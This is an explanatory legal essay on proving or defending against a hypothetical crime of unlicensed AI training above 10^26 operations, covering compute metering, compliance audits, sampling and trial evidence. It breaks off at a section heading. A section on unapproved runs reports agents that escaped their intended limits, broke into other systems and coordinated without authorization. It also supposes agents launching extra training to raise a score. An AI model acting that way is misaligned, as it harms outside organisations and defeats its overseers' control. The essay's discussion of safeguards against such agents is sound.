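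Merging models can lead to double counting. If a developer averages the parameters of two models that it trained separately with 6 × 10^25 operations each, the total is 1.2 × 10^26. If both models started from the same pre-training run of 4 × 10^25 operations and then received 2 × 10^25 each, it makes sense to count the shared run once, for a total of 8 × 10^25. The Frontier Model Forum would count separately trained models as one only if the developer later trains them together, so a chatbot and a safety filter that only work side by side would remain two models.

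A developer may also build on someone else's model. Under the illustrative clause, a company that takes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and adds 2 × 10^25 has passed the threshold, because the clause counts work "whoever performed it." The EU is more lenient, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A company that modifies another's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, which here would be 3 × 10^25. The company may struggle to find out the original figure. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that developers often do not report compute straightforwardly, so its database of notable models relies partly on estimates. A careful company would ask the original developer in writing and leave a wide margin if it got no answer.

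Restarts are common in long runs. Developers save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, every few hours and return to the latest one after a crash. If the worked run saves every four hours, each crash wastes at most 2.8 × 10^23 operations, so twenty crashes could waste more than 5 × 10^24. A hardware meter counts this discarded work. If the statute excludes it, as the Frontier Model Forum does with discarded branches, the developer can subtract it only if its records identify the checkpoint from which each restart began.

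Rented computing counts the same as a developer's own. The developer should calculate each cluster separately and add the results, because the chips, hours and utilization may differ. If a cloud company owned 10,000 of the 50,000 chips in the worked example and the developer's meter didn't count them, the final reading would be 8.2 × 10^25.

The count continues after the developer releases the model. The European Commission treats a developer's later work on a model as part of that model's lifecycle and expects monitoring to continue. A model released at 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP would cross the threshold after three updates of 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP each.

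### Before the run starts

The earliest control is a written estimate. The European Commission expects one before the large pre-training run, since developers plan such runs and reserve chips well in advance. Erben and colleagues likewise propose that developers notify regulators when they commit resources to pre-training. A useful estimate would give both counts, the source of each input, the margin of error and the later stages the developer has planned. A dated copy is good evidence of what the developer expected and why.

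The estimate is weak evidence of what happened afterwards, because plans change. If the model in the worked run is still improving on day 60, the engineers will want to continue. Training on another 4 trillion tokens would raise even the model-based count to 1.02 × 10^26. The estimate helps in court only if the developer updated it whenever someone changed the number of tokens, the chips or the size of the model.

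To enforce the estimate, the developer can connect it to the job scheduler, the program that assigns work to the chips. The scheduler would not start a large job without an approval that names the model, the license if there is one, and the maximum number of operations. This shows that the developer had a working barrier and that a particular person checked the license before the run began.

The developer need not put every small experiment through this process. On the chips in the worked run, 10^26 operations would take about 28 million chip-hours even at full peak speed. A project far below that cannot have crossed the threshold, whatever its utilization was. (The figure is about 14 million for 8-bit training.)

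A scheduler that looks at each job separately can easily miss a large run that an engineer has split into a hundred small ones, perhaps for good technical reasons. The solution is to attach a running total of compute to every saved copy of the model, so that a job which loads the copy starts from that total instead of zero. Administrators may still be able to start jobs without the scheduler, and a cloud company's cluster will have its own scheduler. The developer has to restrict both routes, or at least record who used them.

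### While the run is going

Live metering keeps both counts up to date during training, using the training software's reports of tokens processed and the chips' reports of their activity. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer* proposes a shared measurement standard that would start from the activity counters already on current AI chips, because using them would take little or no extra effort.

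A meter's readings show what the developer could have known at any point in the run. Most dangerous errors come from machines the meter does not cover, or from gaps in the data. If the link to a data center fails for six hours and the software records zero, the total for the worked run will be about 4.3 × 10^23 operations too low. The software should instead count the chips as running at their previous rate until someone proves otherwise. The two counts should also not share an input, because a developer that works out utilization from the token count has calculated the same number twice.

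An alarm that goes off when the two counts disagree would be more useful than one that goes off when the total approaches the threshold. By day 10 of the worked run, the hardware-based count would be 1.71 × 10^25 and the model-based count 1.50 × 10^25. An alarm set to a 10 percent gap would have gone off by then, giving the engineers about seven weeks to find the cause before the higher count crossed 10^26.

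Records of alarms show when the company learned of a problem and what it did. They can hurt the developer as easily as help it, because an alarm that someone read and dismissed is evidence of recklessness or worse. Alarms also fail when they go to an employee who has left, or go off so often for trivial reasons that people stop reading them. A developer should send alarms to someone with the authority to halt the run, and require a written reason before anyone closes one.

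An automatic stop works even when nobody reads the alarm. It needs an accurate meter but does not need to be quick, because the run in the worked example takes almost three days to go from 9.5 × 10^25 to 10^26. A stop at 9.5 × 10^25 is safe if the meter is accurate to within 5 percent, but if the meter could be off by 30 percent, the true total could already be above 1.2 × 10^26. A developer with that meter should set the stop at 7.7 × 10^25.

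The developer can test the stop by setting a tiny limit on a small job and checking that the job ends. It should repeat the test after software updates. A successful test shows only that the mechanism worked on that day with that software. The stop might still fail to halt a second cluster, or an engineer might be able to restart the job.

A developer that stops a training run will be strongly tempted to restart it. Stopping loses almost no training if the developer saves a checkpoint first, but at $2 per chip-hour, 50,000 idle chips cost $2.4 million a day. Waiting three weeks for a license would cost about $50 million unless the developer had other work for the chips. The people who bear that cost should not be able to raise the limit by themselves.

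### Logs, power and bills

All this evidence is worth little if the developer could have written it afterwards, as Tesco's store manager did with part of his record book.

A tamper-evident log makes such rewriting detectable. The software runs each entry through a formula that produces a short code, called a hash. Changing even one digit of the entry produces a different hash. Each new entry includes the hash of the one before it, so anyone who alters an old entry breaks the link to the next. The developer could still rebuild the rest of the chain. To show that it hasn't, it can send the latest hash every day to an outsider, such as the licensing agency. The hash reveals nothing about the training, but the outsider can later check that the developer's log still produces the same hash.

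The log should record, for each period, which job ran, which checkpoint it started from, the type and number of chips, the precision, the tokens and the meter readings. It should also record every change to a limit and every manual override, and who made it. With daily hashes, a court could be confident that the entries existed on the day in question and had not been changed since. The entries could still have been false when written, which is one reason for independent checks, and the log would not show that a machine had been left out.

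Power and billing records can reveal machines missing from the count because they come from people who had no part in counting the operations. In the version of the worked run where the meter misses 10,000 rented chips, the developer has used 36 million chip-hours after 30 days, but its log accounts for only 28.8 million. The cloud company's first monthly bill would reveal the difference roughly four weeks before the hardware-based count should have reached 10^26. The bill helps only if it arrives in time and someone in finance passes it to the engineers.

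Electricity use provides a similar check on data centers the developer runs itself. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, running 50,000 chips for 60 days takes about 101 gigawatt-hours, while running 40,000 takes about 81. A developer could notice a gap of that size, but it could not tell from electricity use whether utilization was 35 or 40 percent, because a chip's power use is not exactly proportional to the arithmetic it performs.

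This comparison can uncover a run that nobody registered, while the other controls cover only runs the developer already knows about. The developer subtracts approved training, experiments, idle time and the work of answering users from all the chip-hours it owned or rented. If the unexplained remainder is far below 28 million chip-hours, it is too small to include a separate run of 10^26 operations at 16-bit precision, although it could still include extra work on a model that was already close to the threshold. The comparison is least reliable for the work of answering users, which can occupy many chips and looks much like training on an electricity bill. A developer cannot account for the remainder unless its own records separate the two.

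## Showing that audits and the compliance program worked

A developer with accurate meters and a secure log can still lose its case, because the court will ask whether anyone acted on what they showed. The developer's compliance program consists of the people, rules and checks meant to ensure that someone does. No government has published a test for programs to prevent unlicensed AI training, but British and American authorities have published tests for programs to prevent bribery, fraud and other corporate crime.

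### The official tests

The UK government's *Guidance to organisations on the offence of failure to prevent fraud* sets out six principles: commitment from the top, risk assessment, proportionate procedures, due diligence on people who act for the organization, communication (including training), and monitoring and review. The guidance on preventing bribery and tax evasion uses the same six, according to the Fraud Advisory Panel's *Failure to prevent fraud offence*.

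A company that departs from the guidance can still prove that its procedures were reasonable, but complying with some other set of regulations does not automatically prove this. The guidance is strictest about risk assessment. It says that courts will rarely think it reasonable to have done none, and that they may treat an out-of-date assessment as unfit for purpose.

American prosecutors ask three questions from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024): is the program well designed, does the company apply it in good faith with enough resources and authority, and does it work in practice? A commentary on JD Supra fairly calls these questions "rather vague," although the department has published many more detailed ones under each. The 2024 edition added questions about how companies manage AI risks, give compliance staff access to data and protect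 whistleblowers, according to Covington's *DOJ Updates Guidance for Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024).

A good compliance program is not a general defense in the United States. A company is normally guilty of crimes that its employees commit within the scope of their jobs and for its benefit, and Slabe points out that the quality of its safeguards makes no difference to its guilt. Prosecutors do consider the program when deciding whether to charge the company, and judges consider it when setting the fine. Reporting the offense can matter even more. Debevoise & Plimpton's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) explains that, under a policy announced in March 2026, companies that report their own misconduct to the Justice Department may avoid charges entirely. Some companies that don't qualify can still get 50 to 75 percent off the low end of the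 sentencing range, according to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*. If the range started at $20 million, the fine would be between $5 million and $10 million.

Under the illustrative AI clause, the same evidence could lead to an acquittal, because the statute makes reasonable care a defense. Repairs made after an overrun would come too late for that defense, though American prosecutors also give credit for later improvements when deciding how to treat a company.

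### Turning the tests into duties

The British guidance recommends that the head of compliance have direct access to the board or chief executive, whatever the usual reporting line. An AI developer needs to go further and give one named officer the power to stop a run without asking anyone, since a run can cross the threshold between board meetings. Under the guidance, a program should also keep working when staff are ill, on leave or between jobs. Training continues through the night, so the officer needs a deputy on call. A prosecutor would probably ask whether the officer had ever used the power. If she had halted two runs and the head of research had restarted both the same afternoon, her title would be poor evidence that she could keep a run stopped.

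The risk assessment should list the ways this particular company could exceed 10^26 operations without a license. If the company decides not to address one of those risks, it should follow the guidance and record the decision, along with the name and position of the person who authorized it. Companies typically review their fraud risks every year or so, which is too slow for a developer that may open a data center, change its chips and add a new stage of reinforcement learning within a few months. Each of those changes should prompt a review.

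Anyone who can start a computing job or rent more chips needs to be taught which operations count toward the total. So do the finance staff who receive the cloud bills, because they may be the first to see a discrepancy. Skansen lost its bribery case partly because it could not show that its staff had read its policies, but a list of people who attended a course is only slightly better evidence. A developer could instead give its engineers an example model with several training stages and ask them for the total, which would show whether they leave anything out, such as the synthetic data.

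The guidance warns that senior managers' statements are not enough if middle managers ignore them and encourage junior staff to get around the rules. At an AI developer, a middle manager is likely to have a release date to meet. The guidance suggests checking whether bonuses and time pressure encourage people to cut corners. A bonus for finishing a run on schedule could easily have that effect.

What a company can reasonably be expected to do about contractors depends on how much control it has over them. A company usually controls only its direct supplier, so the guidance suggests asking that supplier to impose similar terms on its own suppliers. A developer could require its cloud company to provide daily usage records, report any meter faults promptly and pass both duties on to anyone whose data center it uses. Checks designed for another risk may not help. Many companies send cloud suppliers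 a long security questionnaire, but a supplier could answer every question well even if its usage meter was wrong.

Staff also need a way to report a problem that their manager would prefer to ignore. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is a useful template. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must let certain employees report dangers and violations anonymously. These developers must update the employee monthly and share the reports quarterly with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. But the Act covers only employees responsible for the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who counts operations might not qualify, and a clerk who pays the cloud bills almost certainly would not, so a developer should open its own channel to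 all staff.

Discipline is the hardest part to get right. The guidance suggests telling staff the outcome of investigations, which shows that the rules apply to senior people too. A company that lets its best researcher bypass the approval system signals to everyone else that approval is optional. But if it punishes engineers who report their own counting errors, they will stop reporting them. It makes more sense to punish concealment and deliberate evasion, and to treat honest mistakes that staff report promptly as faults in the system.

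### What an internal audit should test

An internal audit is the company's own check on whether its controls work. The British guidance recommends that people who did not write the prevention plan should test it. At a developer, the auditors should also report to the board, not to the executive who runs training.

The auditors' first job is to find out whether the list of training runs is complete. Checking runs picked from the list can show only that those entries are accurate. To find a run that nobody entered, auditors have to start from the bills and power records and repeat the developer's own comparison of chip-hours.

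They should then compare the estimates made before each run with the final logs. One estimate that turns out 15 percent too low may mean little, but if a developer's last twelve runs all finished between 5 and 20 percent above their estimates, the method probably leaves something out. If estimates were as likely to be too high as too low, twelve low estimates in a row would happen about once in 4,000 times (2^12 = 4,096). On that record, a run planned at 9 × 10^25 operations should end between 9.45 × 10^25 and 1.08 × 10^26, so the company should apply for a license before it starts.

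A mismatch can also be deliberate. In an example from the British guidance, a company has a permit to discharge a limited amount into a river, and its head of technical operations falsifies the monitoring system so that the company can discharge more without paying penalties. The company could be guilty of failing to prevent fraud, separately from any environmental offense. A British developer whose manager falsified compute reports to avoid a regulator's penalties could face the same charge.

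The auditors' last task is to check whether alarms led to action. If there were only a few dozen serious alarms in a year, they can read all of them and trace each one to a decision, establishing who saw it, how soon, what they did, and whether the run continued in the meantime. An unannounced drill is a better test. The auditors feed a false reading into the meter and time the response. If the company takes nine days to notice, it learns that the alarm does not work without having to go through a real emergency.

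### What 300 random checks can find

Auditors cannot recount every job, so they usually test a sample. Suppose a developer recorded 20,000 training jobs last year and 1 percent of the entries are wrong. An auditor picks 300 at random and checks each one thoroughly. Each pick has a 99 percent chance of being a correct entry, so the chance that all 300 are correct is

> 0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

and the auditor has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. With 100 checks, the chance would be only about 63 percent.

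If all 300 entries are correct, the auditor can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1 percent. That is reassuring about the quality of the records, but 1 percent of 20,000 jobs is 200, and a single run is enough to commit the licensing crime.

Now suppose only one of the 20,000 entries is wrong, because an engineer recorded a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations as a minor experiment of 10^22. The chance that a sample of 300 includes that entry is 300 ÷ 20,000, or 1.5 percent. For a 95 percent chance, the auditor would have to check 19,000 entries. If the engineer left the run off the list, the auditor could not find it by sampling the list.

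Financial auditors often deal with a similar problem by giving large transactions a better chance of selection. An AI auditor could select runs with probability proportional to their recorded compute, or check every run above 10^24 operations. Either method would almost certainly select a run recorded as 8 × 10^25 operations whose true total was 1.1 × 10^26, but would not help with the concealed run, because the false entry makes it look tiny.

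Sampling the chips works much better. Suppose the developer has 100,000 chips, which gives 36.5 million chip-days in a year. At the speed in the earlier worked run, the concealed run would have taken 50,000 chips about 64 days, or 3.2 million chip-days, which is nearly 9 percent of the total. The auditor picks 60 chip-days at random and finds out what each chip was doing on that day. The chance that none of them belongs to the concealed run is

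> (1 − 0.088)^60 ≈ 0.004

or less than half a percent. Sixty checks on the chips are far more effective than 300 checks on the list, because a run that large has to occupy a great deal of hardware whatever anyone writes about it.

The auditor still has to build the list of chips from bills and equipment records, so that it includes rented ones. The auditor must also examine the job itself and not just its label, since an engineer hiding a run could easily label it as answering users.

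### Runs that nobody approved

An engineer with administrator access might start a large run without approval because the approval process is slow. A contractor tuning a model for the developer might train it for longer than agreed. Under the illustrative clause, a developer charged over such a run would probably need to prove that its leaders had set up a proper system to prevent it and had taken reasonable steps to make that system work. It would help if the company had limited how much compute each person could use without approval and had removed contractors' access on the day their work ended.

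AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision and can often write and run code, make this harder. During 2026, several leading developers disclosed that agents had escaped their intended limits during testing and broken into other organizations' systems. Slabe says the agents in the largest incident communicated without authorization and took on one another's goals. None of the incidents he describes involved unlicensed training. But an agent that has permission to submit jobs and is trying to improve a model's score could decide that more training is the best way to do it.

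Limits on individual agents would not be enough. Suppose a developer lets each agent use up to 10^23 operations without approval, which would cost about $140,000 at the prices used earlier. A thousand agents working on the same model could together reach 10^26. That many agents is plausible, since investigators found that more than a thousand had used the same unauthorized message board in the July attack. The limit has to apply to the model and to all the agents together. Each agent should also have its own account, so that the log records which agent started a job, and no agent should be able to approve another's request.

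The prosecution would have to show that the company trained the model, but not what an AI agent knew or intended, because strict liability does not require a guilty mind. The illustrative clause defines a developer as someone who "directs" training, so a company could argue that it directed nothing because no human asked for the run. Prosecutors would reply that the company gave the agents their task, their access and the use of its chips. Prosecutors seem to have the better argument, but a legislature could settle the matter by stating that training started by a developer's AI system counts as the developer's own.

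The company would then have to prove that it took care. After the 2026 disclosures, it would struggle to convince a court that it could not have foreseen agents ignoring their limits. Anthropic's review of its old tests found three intrusions, which shows that audits can work but also that the company's monitoring had missed them. A court would give more credit to a developer that carried out such reviews routinely than to one that started them in response to news about a competitor.

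### Rules for outside audits

The company designs and pays for its internal audits, so legislators have begun to write rules for outside audits. None of the measures below deals with a licensing crime.

| Measure | Status | Audit provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Enacted; audits begin on January 1, 2028 | Large frontier developers must have an independent audit every year |
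| California SB 813 | Enacted; takes effect on January 1, 2027 | A state agency will designate organizations to assess AI systems; developers need not use them |
| California AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | Creates a state registry of AI auditors and rules on their independence |
| White House accord | Signed on September 29, 2026; voluntary | Covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee |
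| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Would introduce independent audits |

Illinois has gone furthest by requiring independent audits of frontier developers, which neither California nor New York does, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must get access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, although the developer can insist that the auditor read those documents on the developer's premises and take no notes. The audit report must describe any material failure to comply and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have real authority. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days. A developer that skips the audit faces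 a civil penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

An Illinois audit would do little to help a developer charged with unlicensed training. The auditor checks compliance with rules about safety frameworks and public reports, and could do so properly without recounting the operations in any training run. The Act also applies only to developers that have trained a model above 10^26 operations. A company that has undercounted all its models and believes it is below that threshold would not think it needed an audit, so it would keep undercounting.

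The same Act also requires registration, which is closer to a license, although the agency does not decide whether a developer may train. From January 1, 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, which is unlikely to deter a company that spends $140 million on one training run.

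California's two laws are about the auditors. Under SB 813, the Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to start selecting and regulating independent verification organizations, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Senator McNerney's office, which sponsored the bill, calls the framework voluntary. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed late amendments that made this clear and removed a proposed state commission on AI standards, but still called the framework premature. AB 1405, which the governor signed in the same month according to CIO Dive, bars registered auditors from negotiating for a job with a company while they are auditing it. Violators can be removed from the registry and referred to the attorney general, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405*.

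President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House accord, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. No court could convict a company for breaking a voluntary promise, but a prosecutor could use the accord as evidence of what leading companies thought was reasonable. A signatory that never appointed an external auditor would then have to explain why.

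Research on auditing frontier developers supports outside checks, though mostly by analogy. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points to aviation, where software makers must keep records that let authorities trace each stage of development. It argues that these duties helped aviation innovate by reducing uncertainty about liability. It also cites interviews in the nuclear industry in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good governance records can reduce a company's exposure to liability. But those industries had decades to develop their standards, and the interviews concerned what people expected courts to do. Neither the aviation example nor the interviews are direct evidence that an outside auditor would catch an error in a compute count.

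### How much weight a certificate deserves

A developer that has passed an outside audit will show the certificate to the court. The UK government says that an ordinary audit of a company's financial statements is not designed to find every fraud and cannot by itself be a sufficient defense. An audit of compute records deserves more weight, but how much depends on what the auditor tested, when, and with how much access. For example, a certificate from January is weak evidence of compliance for a cluster that the developer rented in May.

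The certificate's value also depends on how often the auditor fails bad compliance programs, and the court must assess that value for a developer that did cross the threshold. Suppose that 100 developers crossed it, and that 70 of them had bad programs and 30 had good ones. A strict auditor passes all the good programs and catches nine in ten of the bad ones, so 37 developers have certificates, and 81 percent of them had good programs. If a lenient auditor passes all the good programs but catches only three in ten of the bad ones, 79 developers have certificates, and only 38 percent of them had good programs. Judges do not decide cases with invented percentages, but the comparison shows why a certificate from an auditor that rarely fails anyone should not satisfy the balance of probabilities.

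Independence rules help only partly. Even if the fee does not depend on the result, the developer chooses the auditor and can choose a different one next year. There are few frontier developers, so losing one client could hurt a specialist firm badly. A licensing agency could reduce the pressure to please clients by assigning auditors itself or by making developers change them every few years.

An early version of California's SB 813 would have required courts to presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model. The presumption would have applied in lawsuits over injury or property damage, and the plaintiff could have tried to prove otherwise. The legislature's summary of the final law does not mention this presumption.

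A similar presumption in the AI offense would have a larger effect. Normally the developer must prove that it took care. If a certificate created a presumption of care, the prosecution would have to prove carelessness against every certified developer, and only developers without a certificate would still have to prove care. The largest companies could most easily afford one. It would be better to let the court weigh the certificate with the other evidence, and to make the auditor's full report and working papers available so that both sides can examine what the auditor did.

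### The warning that nobody acted on

An audit can also defeat the defense. One question in the British guidance is whether any internal or external audit has raised concerns that the organization has not acted on.

Suppose a developer's internal auditors discover in March that the company's compute meter does not count chips rented from one cloud company. They rate the problem moderate and assign it to an infrastructure manager with a June deadline. The manager is busy with a product launch and gets the deadline moved to September, then to December. In October, a run passes 10^26 operations while the meter shows 8.2 × 10^25.

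Without the audit, the developer might have argued that it reasonably believed the screen was right. It can't argue that now, because its own report explains why the screen was wrong, and a reasonable person who had read the report would not have relied on the screen. It also can't say that it took all reasonable care, since the repair was apparently simple enough for someone to schedule it for June. The developer would probably still lose even if the rest of the program was excellent, with a capable officer, good training and a clean certificate from an outside firm. If the manager realized that the October run was using the uncounted chips and let it continue, prosecutors could argue that he was reckless.

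Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that the industry complied formally while habitually engaging in "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. The developer in the example recorded the warning, assigned it an owner and a date, and moved the date twice, all without hiding anything. Each step would have looked orderly to anyone who checked only that the paperwork was complete.

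The result could be different if the developer had acted on the warning. Suppose the manager had spent a week on the problem in March, added the rented chips to the meter and tested the repair on a small job, but a later update from the cloud company had undone the repair without notice. The meter would still have been wrong in October, but the company would have had a reason to trust it and dated records of the repair and the test. A court could find that the company had taken reasonable care.

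## How a prosecution would be tried and judged

If the illustrative clause were in force in Canada, the licensing agency might begin to suspect that a developer had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. The suspicion could come from the developer's own report, a worried employee, a cloud company's usage records or a routine inspection. How the agency then gathers evidence can affect what the trial court is able to admit.

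### Records the developer had to hand over

Regulators can often inspect a business's records and demand answers without a warrant, while police investigating a crime usually can't. A court may therefore have to decide when an inspection turned into a criminal investigation. The leading Canadian case on this is the Supreme Court's decision in *R. v. Jarvis* (2002).

The tax authority had learned from an anonymous letter that Warren Jarvis, an Alberta farmer, was not declaring income from selling his late wife's art. An auditor met him on April 11, 1994, and took his sales records without warning him about his rights. On May 4 she passed her file to criminal investigators, and she deliberately kept this from him despite repeated questions about the audit. The investigators later used the audit powers to get his bank records.

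The court held that officials must stop using audit powers once the predominant purpose of their inquiry is to establish guilt. Grounds for suspicion don't prove that the purpose has changed. A court also looks at how the officials behaved, whether the auditor was acting as the investigators' agent, and whether the evidence is relevant only to guilt. The April records were admissible because no criminal investigation had begun, and the auditor was free to pass them on. The court excluded the bank records.

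If an AI inspector copied a developer's compute logs in March and referred the case to investigators in May, the investigators could use the logs. If they then used the inspection powers in July to demand the engineers' messages, a court would probably exclude the messages from an engineer's trial. BarTalk's *Criminal Law* (2021) reports that applications based on *Jarvis* usually fail, but that a successful one can get most of the evidence excluded and lead to an acquittal.

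These rules would help the engineer much more than the company. Jarvis relied on his right to liberty because he faced prison, and a company cannot be imprisoned. In *British Columbia Securities Commission v. Branch and Levitt*, the Supreme Court of Canada held that the constitutional protection against self-incrimination does not apply to corporations, although people who must testify for them may have immunity for their own evidence.

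The judges in *Branch* left open what should happen to documents that exist only because a statute requires them. A compute report filed with a licensing agency would be such a document. The court dealt with a similar one later in 1995, in *R. v. Fitzpatrick*. Prosecutors wanted to prove that a fisher had exceeded his quota by using his radio reports and daily logs, both of which the law required. The court allowed it. He had chosen to work in a regulated fishery, he made the reports before anyone was investigating him, and the quota system could not work without them. (The prosecution dropped the case on the day set for his new trial, according to the case summary *R v. Brendon Fitzpatrik*.)

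In *R. v. White* (1999), the same court refused to let prosecutors use a driver's compulsory accident report against her. A developer's routine compute reports resemble the fishing logs, but an engineer's mandatory report of an overrun would be more like the driver's, because it would describe a possible offense that had already happened. A legislature that wants candid overrun reports should promise not to use them against the individuals who sign them.

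By contrast, the European Court of Human Rights held in *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996) that prosecutors had made Ernest Saunders's trial unfair by using answers he had been compelled to give. Government inspectors had questioned Saunders, chief executive of the brewer Guinness, about a takeover, and prosecutors read his answers to the jury over three days. The court rejected the argument that the complexity of corporate fraud justified using them. It also said that the right against self-incrimination does not cover material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as documents seized under a warrant. In 1999 the British Parliament restricted prosecutors' use of compelled answers.

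On that reasoning, a British court could admit a developer's logs but not an executive's compelled account of why she trusted them. Compulsory reports are harder to classify, since they are neither existing documents nor answers given under questioning. In *O'Halloran and Francis v. United Kingdom* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights upheld a rule that made car owners say who was driving, partly because people who choose to keep cars accept the rules that come with them. The court would probably allow routine compute reports to be required too.

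American companies have no Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a person who keeps a company's records must produce them even if they incriminate that person.

### What the prosecution proves first

At trial, the prosecution first has to prove that the training took place, how much computing power it used in total, and that there was no license. The missing license is usually easy to prove, because an official can produce the agency's register. Prosecutors would use contracts, approval records and the user accounts that started each job to show who directed the training.

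If prosecutors fail to prove any one of these elements, the developer is acquitted without having to show care. If they prove them all, the developer must prove due diligence. Judges sometimes confuse the two stages. Vanderhoek's chapter in Ingelson's collection describes *R. v. Keough*, in which a trial judge acquitted the accused after asking whether the evidence of care left a reasonable doubt. An appeal court overturned the acquittal because that is the wrong test for the defense.

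The division also affects which arguments are worth making. In *R. v. Arbuckle*, the herring case, the defense argued that the officers' samples were not random and presented no evidence of care. It won at trial but lost on appeal, because the allowance for undersized fish was a defense that the fishers had to prove. With a compute threshold, however, the total would be part of the act that the prosecution must prove, so a developer could win by raising a reasonable doubt about the count.

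### Experts and the compute estimate

The prosecution's expert would probably estimate the run's compute from the chips, electricity and bills, and the developer's expert from the model and its training data. As the earlier worked example showed, these methods can put the same run on opposite sides of the threshold. The experts would then argue over utilization, recomputation and discarded work. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), an American judge deciding whether to admit their evidence would ask whether others had tested the method and what its error rate was.

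The error rate matters most when the overrun is small. Suppose the prosecution's expert estimates 1.025 × 10^26 operations, with a typical error (one standard deviation) of 2 percent. If errors follow a bell curve, there is about an 11 percent chance that the true total is below the threshold, which could well amount to reasonable doubt. With a typical error of 1 percent, the chance falls below 1 percent. If the estimate is 1.08 × 10^26, the chance is only about one in 10,000, even with a typical error of 2 percent. Prosecutors would be wise to pick cases where the lowest plausible estimate is above 10^26.

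A developer that disputes the prosecution's compute count risks weakening its own due-diligence defense. If its expert persuades the judge that nobody can measure compute to within 10 percent, the prosecutor will ask why the developer thought it was safe to stop at 9.5 × 10^25. Challenging a specific mistake in the prosecution's calculation does less damage to the defense.

### Who speaks for the developer

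A developer needs witnesses to prove due diligence. It cannot do so through its lawyer's closing speech, though Vanderhoek says some defense lawyers try. The engineer who ran the meter can explain the figures, and the officer responsible for stopping runs can say what happened when an alarm went off. At least one senior person must also testify about what the leaders did, because the court is judging the company's own care. An outside auditor can strengthen the defense, but only on the things the auditor tested.

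An individual accused may refuse to testify, and a Canadian court cannot treat that silence as evidence of guilt, as Department of Justice Canada's *Section 11(c)* explains. But an engineer who had to prove a personal defense of reasonable care would usually have to testify, because silence cannot satisfy a legal burden. The illustrative clause avoids this problem for individuals by requiring the prosecution to prove their knowledge.

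A company has no right to silence at its trial, so prosecutors can call its employees to testify against it. But if they try an engineer alongside the company, they cannot call the engineer, who is also an accused. Prosecutors who need the engineer to testify about an ignored alarm may therefore prefer to charge only the company.

### Internal reviews and legal privilege

After discovering an overrun, a developer will usually ask lawyers to review what went wrong. Legal privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of court, and it can protect documents prepared mainly for litigation. The developer may want to show the court the review's favorable findings and withhold the rest.

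Courts generally don't let a party rely on legal advice and also keep it secret. In *R. v. Campbell* (1999), Canadian police defended a drug operation by saying that they had relied on legal advice, and the Supreme Court of Canada held that they could not then keep the advice secret. A developer that cited its lawyers' review as proof of care would probably have to disclose the related parts of the review.

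A company can't use legal privilege to hide the underlying facts from prosecutors. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court protected employees' communications with company lawyers during an internal investigation, but said the government could still question the employees about what happened. In England, the Court of Appeal protected much of a mining company's internal investigation in *SFO v. ENRC* (2018) because the company had reasonably expected to be prosecuted. Alberta's Court of Appeal was stricter in a 2017 case about a death at a Suncor site. It refused to treat the whole investigation file as privileged and required a decision on the main purpose of each document or group of documents.

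A developer can avoid much of the difficulty by having engineers write a factual report for the court while lawyers advise separately. The developer will probably need the lawyers' review less than it expects, because the defense depends on care taken before the overrun. Routine audits are better evidence of that care, and they are rarely privileged.

A separately charged engineer might want to use the company's privileged review as evidence that someone else was at fault. Under the test applied in the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Brown (J.D.)* (2002), a court can override privilege for the sake of an accused person's defense, but only as a last resort when there is a real danger of a wrongful conviction.

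### Trade secrets and security

Evidence about a training run could reveal a model's size, training methods or security weaknesses, but a court can keep such details from the public. In *Sierra Club v. Canada* (2002), the Supreme Court of Canada approved a confidentiality order for documents about nuclear reactors in China. A company that wants such an order must show that an important interest is at serious risk, that no reasonable alternative would protect it, and that the order's benefits outweigh the harm to open justice. A commercial interest must also matter to the public, so a developer could not rely only on the prospect of losing sales.

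The court often needs little of the secret material. Experts can study the full logs under a confidentiality order, while the public hears the total number of operations, the date of each alarm and the response to it. Counting the operations would almost never require the model's parameters.

Keeping evidence from the accused is harder. In Canada, a Federal Court judge can prohibit the disclosure of information that would harm national security, and the trial judge can halt the prosecution if a fair trial is no longer possible. The American Classified Information Procedures Act lets prosecutors replace secret documents with summaries if the defendant keeps substantially the same ability to mount a defense. In *R. v. H and C* (2004), the House of Lords said British prosecutors might have to drop a case if they could not make the trial fair without revealing a secret. An agency that learned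 of a run only from intelligence sources might therefore have to prove separately, from cloud records and electricity bills, that the run took place.

### Three developers and nine predicted verdicts

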